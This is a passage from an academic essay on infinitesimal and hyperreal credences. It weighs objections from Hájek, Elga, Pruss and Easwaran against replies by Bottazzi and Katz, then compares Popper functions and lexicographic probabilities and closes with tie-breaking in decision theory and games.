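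No definition provably picks out a free ultrafilter, so none provably picks out an infinitesimal in this system, though extra axioms might change that. Hájek's objection therefore still applies to the numbers themselves.

It is less clear that this matters. There are more real numbers than definitions, so most real numbers have no definition either, and few would call real-valued credences defective for that reason. But we can measure a real credence as precisely as we like by asking at which real prices the agent would buy a bet, whereas no real price separates a credence of ε from one of 2ε. To tell them apart we have to compare events with each other, and there are limits to what such comparisons can settle.

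### Giving actual history any infinitesimal

An early argument of this kind concerned chances. On Lewis's account, the laws of nature belong to the system of truths that best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit, where a system's fit is the chance it gives to the actual course of history. Many candidate systems give actual history chance 0, so they fit equally badly. Elga (2004), in *Infinitesimal chances and the laws of nature*, argues that infinitesimals do not solve this problem, because regular functions infinitely close to the same real-valued function can give actual history any infinitesimal value.

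The values are easy to change. Let h be actual history, let P be a regular function that gives h an infinitesimal probability, and let δ be any other infinitesimal. Define a new function Q by

Q(A) = (1 − δ) · P(A | not h), plus δ if A contains h.

Q is finitely additive and regular, and it differs from P by at most an infinitesimal for every event, but it gives h the value δ. If a coin is fair under one system of laws and lands heads with chance 2/3 under another, suitable values of δ can make either system the better fit to the same infinite sequence of tosses.

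Frederik Herzberg replied in 2007 that we build useful models for a purpose, so we need not take every function seriously just because it lies close to a given real-valued one. In the coin example, the natural purpose is to compare the two systems, so we should build both functions in the same way. Suppose that half of N tosses land heads, where N is an infinite hypernatural number. The fair coin gives this sequence probability 1/2ᴺ. The biased coin gives it (2/3)^(N/2) · (1/3)^(N/2), which is (8/9)^(N/2) times as much. That factor is infinitesimal whichever infinite N we use, so the fair coin fits the sequence infinitely better.

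Herzberg's advice works here, but infinitesimals contribute little. After n tosses, half of them heads, the ordinary ratio of the two probabilities is (8/9)^(n/2), which shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so real numbers are enough to tell which system fits better.

### Tripling every infinitesimal

Elga's construction changes the probability of one history and leaves the others almost as they were. Someone who thinks that all sequences of fair coin tosses are equally likely can reject Q for that reason. A theorem Pruss published in 2021 is harder to avoid because its construction changes all the infinitesimals together.

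Every probability P(A) is the sum of its standard part and an infinitesimal part, which may be positive, negative or 0. We can keep the standard part and multiply the infinitesimal part by any positive real number c. For example, suppose c = 3 and the dart lands somewhere in the interval [0, 1).

| The dart lands | Original probability | Infinitesimals tripled |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
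| exactly on 0.5 | ε | 3ε |
| above 0.5 | 1/2 − ε | 1/2 − 3ε |
| on 0.5 or above | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The new values still add up correctly, and a hit on exactly 0.5 still has positive probability. Every comparison also stays the same. The agent still thinks the dart is slightly less likely to land above 0.5 than below it, and exactly as likely to land at or above 0.5 as below it.

The same is true of bets with real payoffs. Suppose one ticket pays 1,000 dollars for exactly 0.5 and 1 dollar for anything above it, while a second pays 1 dollar for anything below 0.5. The first ticket is worth 999ε dollars more on the original probabilities and 2,997ε dollars more on the new ones, so she prefers it either way.

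The result is the same for any real payoffs. The difference in value between two such tickets has the form r + sε, where r and s are real numbers, and tripling ε changes it to r + 3sε. The sign of r decides which ticket is better, unless r is 0, in which case the sign of s decides. Tripling ε changes neither sign.

Pruss proves this for every probability with infinitesimal values and every positive real c. Comparisons between conditional probabilities stay the same too, and the conditional probabilities change by at most an infinitesimal. So an agent's preferences among bets with real payoffs cannot show whether her credence in hitting 0.5 is ε or 3ε. Only bets with infinite or infinitesimal payoffs could show the difference.

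Tripling does not preserve independence. If two dart throws are independent and each has probability ε of hitting 0.5, the probability that both hit it is ε². Tripling makes this 3ε², but the product of the two tripled individual probabilities is 9ε², so the throws are no longer exactly independent. An agent who is sure that they are independent has a reason to reject the new function.

Pruss has another theorem for this case. In suitably saturated systems, the hyperreals can be rearranged in a way that preserves addition, multiplication and order, leaves every real number in place, and moves some infinitesimals. The only rearrangement of the real numbers that preserves addition, multiplication and order is the one that moves nothing. Applying a rearrangement of the hyperreals to a NAP function produces another NAP function with the same comparisons and the same independent events, but with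 different infinitesimals.

One sensible reply is that two functions related in this way describe the same opinions in different notation. If so, her credence is not any particular infinitesimal, and only the relations between her credences have meaning. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers suggested representing an agent by a family of hyperreal functions instead of one, and Pruss allowed that this might avoid his objection. *Underdetermination of Imprecise Probabilities* (2022), a doctoral thesis at the Australian National University, instead recommends dropping regularity and requiring precise probabilities to be real.

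The choice of ultrafilter creates even more indeterminacy than Pruss's theorems show. His transformations never change the standard part of a probability, but changing the ultrafilter can, as with the set of tickets built from factorials. Kremer (2014) made this objection to Wenmackers and Horsten in *Indeterminacy of fair infinite lotteries*.

### Are internal measures exempt?

Bottazzi and Katz reply that Pruss's alternatives are all external when the original function is internal. Suppose a lottery has α tickets, where α is an infinite hypernatural number, and each ticket has probability 1/α. Tripling gives each ticket 3/α, so the ticket probabilities add up to 3, although the probability that some ticket wins is still 1. By transfer, an internal function's ticket probabilities must add up to 1, so the tripled function is external. They prove a similar result for the functions that come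 from exchanging hyperreals. For a given hyperfinite set of outcomes, exactly one internal probability treats them all alike, so they conclude that nothing is underdetermined. Their 2025 paper repeats the point and adds that only internal functions matter to the practice of nonstandard analysis.

This is a good answer to tripling, because someone who believes in a lottery with α tickets should want their probabilities to add up to 1. It is a weaker answer to the exchanges. An exchange maps the whole number system onto itself and carries the internal sets to another collection that obeys the same laws. Anyone who started with that other collection would call the new function internal and the original one external.

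We must also choose the hyperfinite set. Bottazzi and Katz anticipate this objection and reply that ordinary models have the same freedom, since we can measure a spinner's position in degrees or radians. But changing from degrees to radians leaves the probability of every event unchanged, whereas replacing a circle of N equally spaced points with one of 2N points halves the probability of stopping exactly at the top.

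Pruss compares two spinners. The first stops at a random angle. The second does the same, and someone then doubles the angle, subtracting 360 degrees if necessary. Both results are uniformly distributed. But the doubled result is 90 degrees if the pointer stops at either 45 or 225, so 90 degrees should be twice as probable for the second spinner as for the first. The probability of a single point then depends on more than whether the process is uniform.

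Bottazzi and Katz avoid this conclusion by modelling the first spinner with N points and the second, before doubling, with 2N. Each final position then has probability 1/N on both spinners. The calculation is correct, but it treats the two spinners differently even before the doubling. If they are the same kind of device, the same set of points should describe both, and the probabilities again differ by a factor of 2.

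In 2025 Bottazzi and Katz proved that, in standard set theory with the axiom of choice, no combination of the usual requirements on a uniform spinner determines a unique model, whether its values are real or hyperreal. They do not consider this a defect, because different models can capture different aspects of one physical process. That is reasonable for models of a spinner, but it fits less well with the idea that an infinitesimal is a particular agent's degree of belief. The agent would then have as many degrees of belief in a single event as there are useful models of it.

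### A calculation that rules out every infinitesimal

Easwaran argues that hyperreal credences fail for a deeper reason than the difficulty of choosing between them. He begins by trying to calculate the probability that a coin lands heads forever.

Let ε be any positive infinitesimal. By transfer, there is a hypernatural number N such that 1/(2ε) ≤ 2ᴺ < 1/ε. N is infinite because 1/ε is. Suppose the tosses continue past all the natural numbers, up to toss N. If all N tosses land heads, then every toss with a natural number lands heads. So the probability of heads forever is at least 1/2ᴺ, which is greater than ε.

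The argument works for every ε, so the probability would have to be greater than every infinitesimal and smaller than every positive real number, and no such number exists.

Easwaran traces the trouble to the set of ordinary natural numbers, which is external. The proof that N heads in a row have probability 1/2ᴺ uses induction on N, and in the hyperreals induction holds only for internal sets. A model with N tosses therefore assigns no probability to the event that all the ordinary tosses land heads.

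He draws a general conclusion by sorting propositions according to what a hyperreal calculation can say about them:

- **Ordinary terms:** "the first 739 tosses land heads" is a proposition that we can state without mentioning hyperreals. Transfer guarantees that the calculation gives the same answer as the real numbers do, which is never infinitesimal. For a dart hitting the exact centre line of a board, that answer is 0.
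- **Hyperreal terms:** "the first N tosses land heads", with N infinite, can have an infinitesimal probability.
- **External sets:** the calculation gives no answer.

So no calculation of this kind gives an infinitesimal credence to an ordinary proposition. This does not refute NAP or Bernstein and Wattenberg's measure, because both are external functions, whose values do not come from a calculation inside the hyperreals. The N-toss model also describes a different series of tosses from the endless one, just as the lottery on {1, …, α} differs from the lottery on ℕ. Easwaran accepts that values might come from outside, but he has a separate argument against them.

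### The complexity argument

This argument is about what could make a hyperreal number someone's credence. It uses Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the usual axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice.

1. Credences depend on physical facts. Some function takes a complete mathematical description of the physical world, an agent and a proposition, and returns the agent's credence.
2. This function is not so complex that ZF can neither prove nor disprove its existence.
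3. Real numbers are enough to describe all physical quantities.
4. ZF can neither prove nor disprove that there is a function from real numbers to nonstandard hyperreals.
5. Therefore no credence in an ordinary proposition is a nonstandard hyperreal.

The fourth step is a mathematical result. An infinite hypernatural number yields a free ultrafilter, as the argument about H showed, and a free ultrafilter yields a set of coin-toss sequences that has no standard probability. Let S be the set of sequences in which the numbers of the tosses that land heads form a set in the ultrafilter. Changing finitely many tosses never moves a sequence into or out of S, so in the standard theory S could only have probability 0 or 1. But reversing every toss exchanges S with its complement, so S would also need probability 1/2.

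Robert Solovay and Hugh Woodin showed, on the assumption that certain very large infinite sets are possible, that ZF is consistent with the claim that every set of real numbers is Lebesgue measurable. If hyperreals exist, some set of real numbers is not measurable, so on the same assumption ZF cannot prove that hyperreals exist.

The conclusion covers only ordinary propositions. Suppose an agent thinks that positions on a board one metre wide might be hyperreal. Given that they are, her credence that the dart lands within x metres of the centre line might be 2x for every x, including infinitesimal ones. Easwaran allows these infinitesimal credences because the proposition itself mentions a hyperreal.

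Each premise can be challenged. Someone who thinks that minds do not depend on physical facts will reject the first. Easwaran answers that we should not use regularity to settle the philosophy of mind, and he lets credences depend on an agent's dispositions and surroundings as well as her brain. One could also object that rational credences belong to ideal agents, who need not be physically possible. He replies that ordinary idealisations, such as a frictionless surface or a perfect reasoner, remove a limitation, whereas hyperreal credences add structure that nothing physical has. But limited precision is also a limitation, and real-valued credences already go beyond anything we find in people, because no brain distinguishes more than finitely many grades of confidence.

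The premise about physical quantities would be false if voltages in the brain could be hyperreal. Bottazzi and Katz note that, given the limits of measurement, rational numbers would be enough to describe every physical quantity, which makes the real numbers an idealisation too. Yet hyperreal physics might not help the defender of regularity. If the dart can land at any hyperreal position, the probability that it hits the exact centre line has to be smaller than every infinitesimal length on the board, so credences would need a richer number system than the physics, as in Hájek's spinner example.

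For the premise about complexity, Easwaran appeals to the Church–Turing thesis, that a simple abstract computer can carry out every intuitively computable procedure. Stronger versions extend this to every physical process. His premise is much weaker, since ZF proves the existence of many functions that no computer can calculate, including the function that identifies which programs eventually stop. Kanovei and Shelah's definition is explicit, but it does not avoid his argument, because the proof that it defines a hyperreal system needs the axiom of choice.

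This premise seems to me the weakest. ZF's inability to prove that a function exists is a fact about a list of axioms, and mathematicians who accept the axiom of choice believe that the function exists. The premise also excludes de Finetti's real-valued credences for the fair lottery if they cover every set of tickets, because those credences depend on the axiom of choice too. Easwaran can accept this and say that physical agents have credences only in a more limited family of events.

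However, ZF can be enough to construct infinitesimal probabilities if the agent has credences only for a limited family of sets. Suppose an agent has credences about the dart only for sets that consist of finitely many intervals and points. We can give each interval that includes its left endpoint but not its right one a probability equal to its length, and give each point probability ε. The interval from 0.1 to 0.2 then has probability 0.1 + ε with both endpoints and 0.1 − ε with neither. Every probability is a real number plus an integer multiple of ε. We compare two probabilities by their real parts, and by their multiples of ε only if the real parts are equal. Conditional probabilities are ratios of these values.

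These credences are finitely additive and regular, and rotating the interval as if it were a circle leaves them unchanged. They also give the ranking that Thong's example requires. Constructing them requires neither an ultrafilter nor the axiom of choice. However, they are undefined on the infinite set of points that a rotation carries onto part of itself, and they do not satisfy the transfer principle.

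Easwaran says his argument applies only to Robinson's hyperreals, and he thinks other systems are worth exploring. One is John Conway's surreal numbers, in which particular infinitesimals have names. Bottazzi and Katz object that nobody has yet developed a theory of measure for the surreals, which lack a transfer principle. Assigning probabilities to the dart's intervals and points requires far less than such a theory. It also doesn't require choosing a particular infinitesimal, because ε only stands for a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number, and replacing it with 3ε would not change any comparison.

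## Popper functions and lexicographic probabilities

The credences just described for the dart have the form r + sε. We could record each one as a pair of real numbers, (r, s), and compare the second numbers only when the first are equal. So perhaps real numbers could replace infinitesimals. The two main proposals for doing this are Popper functions and lexicographic probabilities. Popper functions, named after Karl Popper, take conditional probability as basic, so an agent can have credences given an event of probability 0. Lexicographic probabilities use an ordered sequence of probability functions instead of a single one, and later functions matter only where earlier ones give 0 or a tie.

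### Conditional probability as the basic notion

A Popper function gives a real number P(A|B) to any events A and B, as long as B is possible. Brickhill and Horsten state the axioms for sentences of a language. For sets of outcomes they amount to two rules:

1. For each possible B, the values P(A|B) form a finitely additive probability, and P(B|B) = 1.
2. P(A ∩ B|C) = P(A|C) · P(B|A ∩ C), whenever A ∩ C is possible.

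The unconditional probability P(A) is P(A|Ω), so the product rule P(A ∩ B) = P(A) · P(B|A) is the second rule with C = Ω. The second rule also applies when C has probability 0, so it relates the agent's credences given different minuscule events.

In *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, Halpern (2018) describes a Popper function for the fair lottery on ℕ, which he credits to Stalnaker. The agent has credences only in finite sets of tickets and in cofinite sets, which leave out finitely many tickets. If B is finite, P(A|B) is the fraction of B's members that belong to A. If B is cofinite, P(A|B) is 1 when A is cofinite and 0 when A is finite.

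Since ℕ is cofinite, ticket 3 has probability 0, and so does the event that ticket 3 or ticket 5 wins. But {3, 5} is finite and has two members, so P({3}|{3, 5}) = 1/2. Given that 3, 5 or 8 wins, the probability of 3 or 5 is 2/3, so by the second rule the probability of 3 is 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/3. This requires no ultrafilter, but it leaves the agent's credence that an even-numbered ticket wins undefined.

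Later in his 1933 book, Kolmogorov gave a real-valued account of conditional probability that rivals Popper functions, and Easwaran has defended it elsewhere. It defines conditional probabilities relative to a whole family of events. Suppose a dart hits a square board at random. Each vertical line then has its own conditional probability that the dart hit the top quarter, and averaging these values over any range of lines must give the ordinary conditional probability for that range. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) uses this definition after proving that a limit over ever smaller neighbourhoods of the observed value does not define a conditional distribution. Because Kolmogorov's values must average correctly, they avoid failures of conglomerability over the chosen family. But changing the value for a single line does not affect any average, so the definition,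 unlike a Popper function, does not settle what the agent should believe if the dart hits exactly the centre line.

### A sequence of probability functions

A lexicographic probability is a sequence P₀, P₁, P₂, … of ordinary real-valued probability functions on the same events. Kemeny used a version of it in 1955, and the economists Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel developed it for decision theory in 1991. An agent's credence in an event A is the list P₀(A), P₁(A), P₂(A), …. She compares two lists at the first place where they differ, like words in a dictionary. To compare bets, she calculates each bet's expected value under every function and compares the resulting lists in the same way.

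For example, let P₀ describe where a dart lands on the square board, and let P₁ describe where it lands on the vertical centre line if it hits that line.

| The dart lands | P₀ | P₁ |
|---|---|---|
| left of the centre line | 1/2 | 0 |
| right of the centre line | 1/2 | 0 |
| on the top quarter of the line | 0 | 1/4 |
| on the rest of the line | 0 | 3/4 |

The agent's credence that the dart lands on the line or to its left is (1/2, 1), and her credence that it lands to the right is (1/2, 0). She therefore thinks it is slightly less likely to land to the right. She prefers a bet that pays one cent if the dart lands to the left of the line, which has the value (0.005, 0), to a bet that pays 1,000 dollars if it hits the line, which has the value (0, 1000).

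To update on an event B, she drops every function that gives B probability 0 and conditions the others by the usual ratio. If she learns that the dart did not land on the left, P₀ gives the right side probability 1, and P₁ stays the same. If she learns that the dart hit the line, she drops P₀, P₁ becomes her main function, and her credence in the top quarter is 1/4. Halpern suggests thinking of the functions as a ranked list of hypotheses about how the world works. When the agent gets evidence that the main hypothesis rules out, she falls back on the next one.

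### A fair lottery has no such sequence

Every sequence of this kind yields a Popper function. To find P(A|B), we condition on B using the first function in the sequence that gives B positive probability. Halpern shows that on a finite set of outcomes, this rule matches Popper functions one to one with the sequences in which each later function puts all its probability on a set to which every earlier function gives probability 0. The dartboard sequence is one of these. In 1986 Wolfgang Spohn proved the same result for infinite sets, provided that all the functions are countably additive.

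The correspondence fails for the fair lottery on ℕ. Suppose some sequence produced Stalnaker's Popper function, and let Q be the first function in it that gives some ticket m positive probability. For any other ticket n, Q is also the first function that gives {m, n} positive probability, so Q({m})/Q({m, n}) = P({m}|{m, n}) = 1/2, and therefore Q({n}) = Q({m}). Infinitely many tickets would then have the same positive real probability, which is impossible.

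A sequence can still be regular if it doesn't have to be fair. For the dart on the interval, Halpern starts with length and then adds, for each point, a function that gives that point probability 1, using the axiom of choice to well-order the points. But an agent with these credences who learned that the dart had hit either 0.3 or 0.7 would be sure that it had hit whichever point comes earlier in the order.

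Two older constructions avoid the problem by loosening the definition. Rényi allowed functions whose total is infinite, so the second function in the lottery can count tickets. Bas van Fraassen gave each function its own domain. For the lottery, his construction can use a uniform probability on tickets 1 to n for each n, followed by the function that gives cofinite sets 1 and finite sets 0. Both constructions yield Stalnaker's function, but neither is a lexicographic probability in the sense defined above.

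### McGee's theorem

The philosopher Vann McGee proved in 1994 that Popper functions are the conditional probabilities obtained by rounding hyperreal probabilities to the nearest real number. Let Q be a regular hyperreal probability, and let P(A|B) be the standard part of Q(A ∩ B)/Q(B). Then P is a Popper function, because standard parts preserve finite sums and products. In the hyperreal lottery, for example, the probability that the winner is even, given that it is a perfect square, rounds to 1/2 for every free ultrafilter, because about half of the perfect squares up to any large n are even.

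Conversely, every Popper function arises in this way. If there are finitely many outcomes, we can sort them into ranks. Rank 0 contains the outcomes with positive probability, rank 1 contains those with positive probability given that no rank 0 outcome occurs, and so on until no outcomes remain. Then we multiply each outcome's conditional probability by εᵏ, where k is its rank, and divide by the total. For the dartboard, each side gets (1/2)/(1 + ε), the top quarter of the line gets (ε/4)/(1 + ε), and the rest of the line gets (3ε/4)/(1 + ε). If there are infinitely many outcomes, McGee does this for every finite collection of basic propositions and combines the results with an ultrafilter.

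Many hyperreal functions give the same Popper function. In the dartboard example, replacing ε with 3ε or ε² changes the infinitesimal values but not the Popper function. On a finite set of outcomes every hyperreal-valued function is internal, so Bottazzi and Katz's reply to Pruss, that rescaled functions are not internal, does not apply here.

### A preference that no Popper function captures

McGee concluded that the Popper and hyperreal approaches "amount to the same thing". Halpern disagrees, because rounding can discard differences that affect choices. Suppose an agent's credence in p is 1/2 + ε and her credence in not-p is 1/2 − ε. A prize of 100 dollars if p is true is worth 50 + 100ε dollars to her, and the same prize on not-p is worth 50 − 100ε, so she prefers the prize on p. But a prize of 101 dollars on not-p is worth 50.5 − 101ε, so she prefers it to both, as she would any prize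 on not-p over 100 dollars, however small the increase.

No Popper function represents these preferences. If P(p) is above 1/2 by a real amount, a slightly larger prize on not-p will not change her mind. If P(p) is exactly 1/2, p and not-p have the same probability, and conditional credences do not distinguish them, because with two outcomes the only other conditions are p and not-p. So any rule that chooses between the prizes using only the Popper function must rank equal prizes on p and not-p equally.

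Lexicographic probabilities handle this case. Let P₀ give p and not-p probability 1/2 each, and let P₁ give p probability 1. A bet that pays 100 dollars if p is true has the value (50, 100), one that pays 100 dollars if p is false has (50, 0), and one that pays 101 dollars if p is false has (50.5, 0). Halpern proves that on a finite set of outcomes, every hyperreal probability has a lexicographic counterpart that yields the same preferences among bets with real payoffs, and vice versa. Hyperreal values are still used in finite cases, as in the game theory paper *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (2025), but for preferences of this kind they are convenient rather than necessary.

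With infinitely many outcomes, every lexicographic probability still has a hyperreal counterpart, but some hyperreal probabilities have no lexicographic one. Halpern's example is a fair lottery on ℕ that assigns credences only to finite and cofinite sets, with each credence built from the same infinitesimal ε. By the argument about equal tickets, no lexicographic probability matches this lottery.

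Halpern defines infinite sums so that hyperreal probabilities can be countably additive, but this does not close the gap. He describes a sequence of outcomes with probabilities 1/2 + ε, 1/4 − ε, 1/8 + ε/2, 1/16 − ε/2 and so on. The obvious choice for P₁ uses the coefficients of ε, but some of these are negative. In the example of p and not-p, where the coefficients are 1 and −1, we can add twice P₀ to get 2 and 0, and then rescale. In the infinite sequence, the real parts shrink so much faster than the coefficients of ε that adding a multiple of P₀, however large, still leaves some values negative.

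### Popper functions and NAP

McGee's hyperreal functions need not satisfy the axioms of NAP. Brickhill and Horsten prove the stronger theorem that every Popper function differs by at most infinitesimals from the conditional probabilities of some regular NAP function, and that every regular NAP function has a Popper function related to it in this way. Since NAP functions satisfy perfect additivity, the Popper values can always come from a probability function on which the probabilities of the parts add up to the probability of the whole, at least in NAP's sense of adding.

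However, the NAP function may need a different set of outcomes. Brickhill and Horsten credit Arthur Pedersen with an example in which ticket 0 has probability ε and each ticket n from 1 onwards has probability (1 − ε)/2ⁿ. Given that ticket 0 or ticket 1 wins, the Popper probability that ticket 0 wins is 0, but a NAP function on the same tickets would have to make this probability a positive real number.

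Their solution is to split each outcome into infinitely many parts. With just tickets 0 and 1, for example, they use only finite sets of parts in which the parts of ticket 1 outnumber the square of the number of parts of ticket 0. If such a set contains k parts of ticket 0, those parts make up less than 1/k of the set. As the sets grow, k grows without limit, so ticket 0 gets an infinitesimal probability. The same method lets NAP come infinitely close to the credences in Pruss's story of the coin and the two lotteries, which it cannot represent directly. But the agent wonders whether ticket 0 will win and has no opinion about which part of that event will occur. The theorem shows that NAP can reproduce her conditional credences, but not that it describes the possibilities she has in mind.

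Brickhill and Horsten also relate NAP to lexicographic order, but this is difficult because the infinitesimal probabilities in the hyperreal lottery have no largest order of magnitude. About n^(1/2) of the first n numbers are perfect squares, about n^(2/3) are of the form m^(3/2) rounded down, and about n^(3/4) are of the form m^(4/3) rounded down, so the probabilities of these sets are roughly α^(−1/2), α^(−1/3) and α^(−1/4). Continuing this pattern gives an endless series of sets, each with a probability infinitely larger than the last but still infinitesimal. In a lexicographic probability, the first function to give each set a positive value would have to come earlier in the sequence than the first to do so for the previous set. This cannot continue forever, because any collection of functions in the sequence has an earliest member.

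For NAP functions with equal weights, Brickhill and Horsten prove that each individual probability can still be written as a sum of terms of ever smaller orders of magnitude. We can then compare two probabilities at the first term where they differ. For example, if α is odd, the probability of an even ticket is 1/2 − (1/2)(1/α). Since terms may be negative, they are not in general values of probability functions.

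Brickhill and Horsten compare the agreement between the three theories to the agreement between different mathematical definitions of an algorithm, and they take the theories' agreement as evidence that all three capture an intuitive notion of probability. The comparison seems too generous, because the standard definitions of an algorithm pick out exactly the same computable functions, whereas Popper functions and NAP functions agree only up to infinitesimals, and sometimes only after a change of outcomes. Halpern's example shows that an agent's choice can depend on an infinitesimal.

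### Are real values enough?

Van Fraassen argued in 1995 that Popper functions and the related lexicographic probabilities are better than hyperreal probabilities, because hyperreal values are far from unique and it is easier to construct a sequence of real-valued functions with the desired conditional probabilities. Easwaran also prefers real values and notes that his complexity argument does not apply to Popper functions or lexicographic probabilities, because they have constructive definitions.

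This last advantage depends on which events the agent has credences in. Stalnaker's function is easy to define, but a Popper function for the fair lottery on all sets of tickets depends on the axiom of choice, as de Finetti's treatment does. Halpern's lottery, which uses one infinitesimal ε and only finite and cofinite sets, is as easy to define as Stalnaker's function.

Easwaran's complaint about surplus detail is stronger. An odd α gives the odd tickets a slight edge, which leads to the preferences of Halpern's agent, and the Popper function rightly omits that edge.

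Popper functions can also rank some events that have the same unconditional probability. "Any ticket but 1" and "any ticket but 2 and 3" both have probability 1, and neither set contains the other. But given that exactly one of these events happens, the winner is 1, 2 or 3, and the first event has probability 2/3. De Finetti compared events this way, and the result is the order that Halpern thinks the agent should have.

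It fails in Thong's dart example, where it gives 1/2 to each of two intervals that differ by a single point. If a point has probability ε, an agent with hyperreal credences gives one interval about 1/2 + 2.5ε and the other about 1/2 − 2.5ε. She is in the same position as Halpern's agent, except that she intends the difference. A lexicographic probability could represent her choice between the two intervals, but not her credences about all the points, because there are infinitely many and they are equally likely.

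Popper functions can also make independence one-sided. Suppose two darts are thrown independently at the interval. Learning that the first hit 0.5 leaves the probability that both hit 0.5 at 0, so the first event seems irrelevant to the second. But learning that both hit 0.5 raises the probability that the first did from 0 to 1. With hyperreal credences, each event raises the probability of the other, because learning that the first dart hit 0.5 raises the probability that both did from ε² to ε.

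Lexicographic probabilities share some of the odd behaviour of infinitesimals. In an example of Halpern's, an event E has credence 1/3 − ε, and the disjoint events F₁, F₂, F₃, … have credences 1/6, 1/12, 1/24 and so on, which add up to 1/3. For every n, the agent prefers a prize on E to the same prize on the union of the first n F events, but she prefers the prize on the union of all the F events to the prize on E. A two-level lexicographic probability produces the same preferences if it gives E the value (1/3, 0) and the union of all the F events the value (1/3, 1/3).

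The real-valued theories are therefore enough for an agent who only needs to learn from minuscule events, and lexicographic probabilities are enough for choices among finitely many outcomes. An agent who holds that every point on the dart's interval is equally likely, and that adding any point to the target makes a hit more likely, needs something more, which pairs (r, s) provide. These pairs add and compare exactly like r + sε in the smallest number system that contains the reals and one infinitesimal, the system in which Halpern's lottery takes its values. Easwaran regards it as largely a matter of terminology whether such extra structure counts as a new kind of number or as real numbers with something added.

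## Infinitesimal credences in decisions

The infinitesimal part of an agent's credences rarely affects what she should do, whether she writes it as a hyperreal or as a second real number. If the prizes are ordinary sums of money, it can only break ties. In games, though, how one player breaks a tie can determine what another player should choose. When a prize is infinitely valuable, the exact size of an infinitesimal credence can determine what the agent should do.

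### Breaking ties

Suppose an agent can choose one of two free tickets. The first pays 10 dollars if a fair coin lands heads on its first toss. The second pays 10 dollars then and also if the coin lands tails forever, an outcome to which she gives infinitesimal credence ε. The first ticket is worth 5 dollars to her and the second 5 + 10ε dollars, so she takes the second. But if the second ticket costs a cent, she should take the first, because 10ε is less than 0.01. Raising the prize for tails forever to a billion dollars would not change this, since a billion times ε is still infinitesimal.

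Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, explain what an infinitesimal credence is by describing a person's choices. Someone offers Rene a free ticket in a fair lottery with countably infinitely many tickets and a prize of 10 dollars. She would rather have the ticket than not, but she would not pay any amount of money for it. If every dollar is worth the same to her, her credence that the ticket will win must be infinitesimal.

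An agent with credence 0 that any given ticket wins can make the same choice if she breaks ties as Easwaran suggests, in favour of an option that is never worse and sometimes better. This rule doesn't settle whether she should prefer 1,000 dollars if ticket 7 wins or 1 dollar if ticket 9 wins, but her conditional credences do. Let D be the event that the two options pay different amounts, here that 7 or 9 wins. The difference between their expected values is P(D) times the expected difference given D, so the size of P(D), if positive, cannot affect which option is better. Given D, the first option is better by 499.50 dollars on average, which a Popper function is enough to calculate. Infinitesimals add something only when the expected difference given D is 0 or infinitesimal, as with Halpern's equal prizes on two events with credences 1/2 + ε and 1/2 − ε.

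### Moves that should never happen

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only her own strategy. The players give probability 0 to any departure from the equilibrium, but whether departing would benefit a player depends on how the others would respond.

*Elementary Non-Archimedean Representations of Probability for Decision Theory and Games* (Hammond, 1992) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players always receive the same payoff. The first player can stop the game, and then each gets 1. If she continues, the second player chooses between a move that gives each of them 2 and a move that gives each of them 0. She should continue and he should choose 2. But there is another Nash equilibrium, in which she stops because he plans to choose 0. He is certain that the game will end before his turn, so both of his plans have an expected payoff of 1 and he has no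 reason to change.

Now suppose he gives credence ε to her continuing by mistake. Planning to choose 2 is worth (1 − ε) + 2ε = 1 + ε to him, and planning to choose 0 is worth 1 − ε. The infinitesimal breaks the tie between these plans, so he plans to choose 2. She expects this and continues, which doubles the payoff for both of them.

Hammond also describes a version with one person, who reaches the choice between 2 and 0 only through a chance event of probability 0. She can ignore that choice unless the event happens, and decide then. The first player in the game can't ignore the second player's choice, because her own decision depends on it.

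In 1975 the game theorist Reinhard Selten dealt with such cases by giving every strategy a small positive real probability, as if the players' hands trembled, and taking the limit as these probabilities shrink to 0. Roger Myerson added in 1978 that worse mistakes should be much less likely than milder ones. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel use lexicographic probabilities instead. In the example, the second player's P₀ gives probability 1 to the first player stopping, and his P₁ gives probability 1 to her continuing. Planning to choose 2 has the value (1, 2) and planning to choose 0 has the value (1, 0), so he prefers planning to choose 2. Hammond reports that these economists used lexicographic probabilities to justify both Selten's and Myerson's kinds of equilibrium.

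### A smaller number system

Infinitesimals have an advantage over basic conditional probabilities when one random move follows another. *Non-Archimedean Subjective Probabilities in Decision Theory and Games* (Hammond 1997) gives an example in which the first move leads to outcome c with probability 0, and otherwise to a second move. The second move leads to b with probability 0, and otherwise to a. Both b and c have probability 0 overall, and the probabilities at the two moves allow the probability of b, given that b or c happens, to be anything from 0 to 1. If instead c has probability ε² at the first move and b has probability ε at the second, where ε is infinitesimal, then multiplying gives b an overall probability of (1 − ε²)ε, so b is infinitely more likely than c.

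Hammond thinks the range of possible probabilities should be as small as possible. We need to add probabilities, multiply them for successive moves, divide them to get conditional probabilities, and compare them. The smallest extension of the reals that has an infinitesimal ε and allows all this is the system used in Halpern's lottery. Its members are ratios of polynomials in ε, such as (ε − 1000ε²)/(1 + ε). To find the sign of a ratio, we replace ε with a small enough positive real number r. This example is positive, because r − 1000r² is positive whenever r is between 0 and 1/1000.

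Hammond objects to using all the hyperreals mainly because they require a free ultrafilter, whose two-valued measure he finds strongly counter-intuitive. For every k, it gives measure 1 to the numbers that leave one particular remainder on division by k. He accepts that transfer makes the hyperreals useful for proving theorems, but he sees no reason to use them all as probabilities if decision theory does not need transfer. Anyone can write down the infinitesimals in his smaller system, so Hájek's complaint that infinitesimals are ineffable is much weaker there.

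Hammond also gives axioms under which an agent's preferences determine her probabilities uniquely, together with real-valued utilities, which measure how much she values each outcome. The expected utility of an option is a series in ε, and she compares two such series lexicographically, coefficient by coefficient. For this result he enlarges the system to include infinite series such as 1 + ε + ε⁴ + ε⁹ + …, which cannot be written as a fraction of polynomials.

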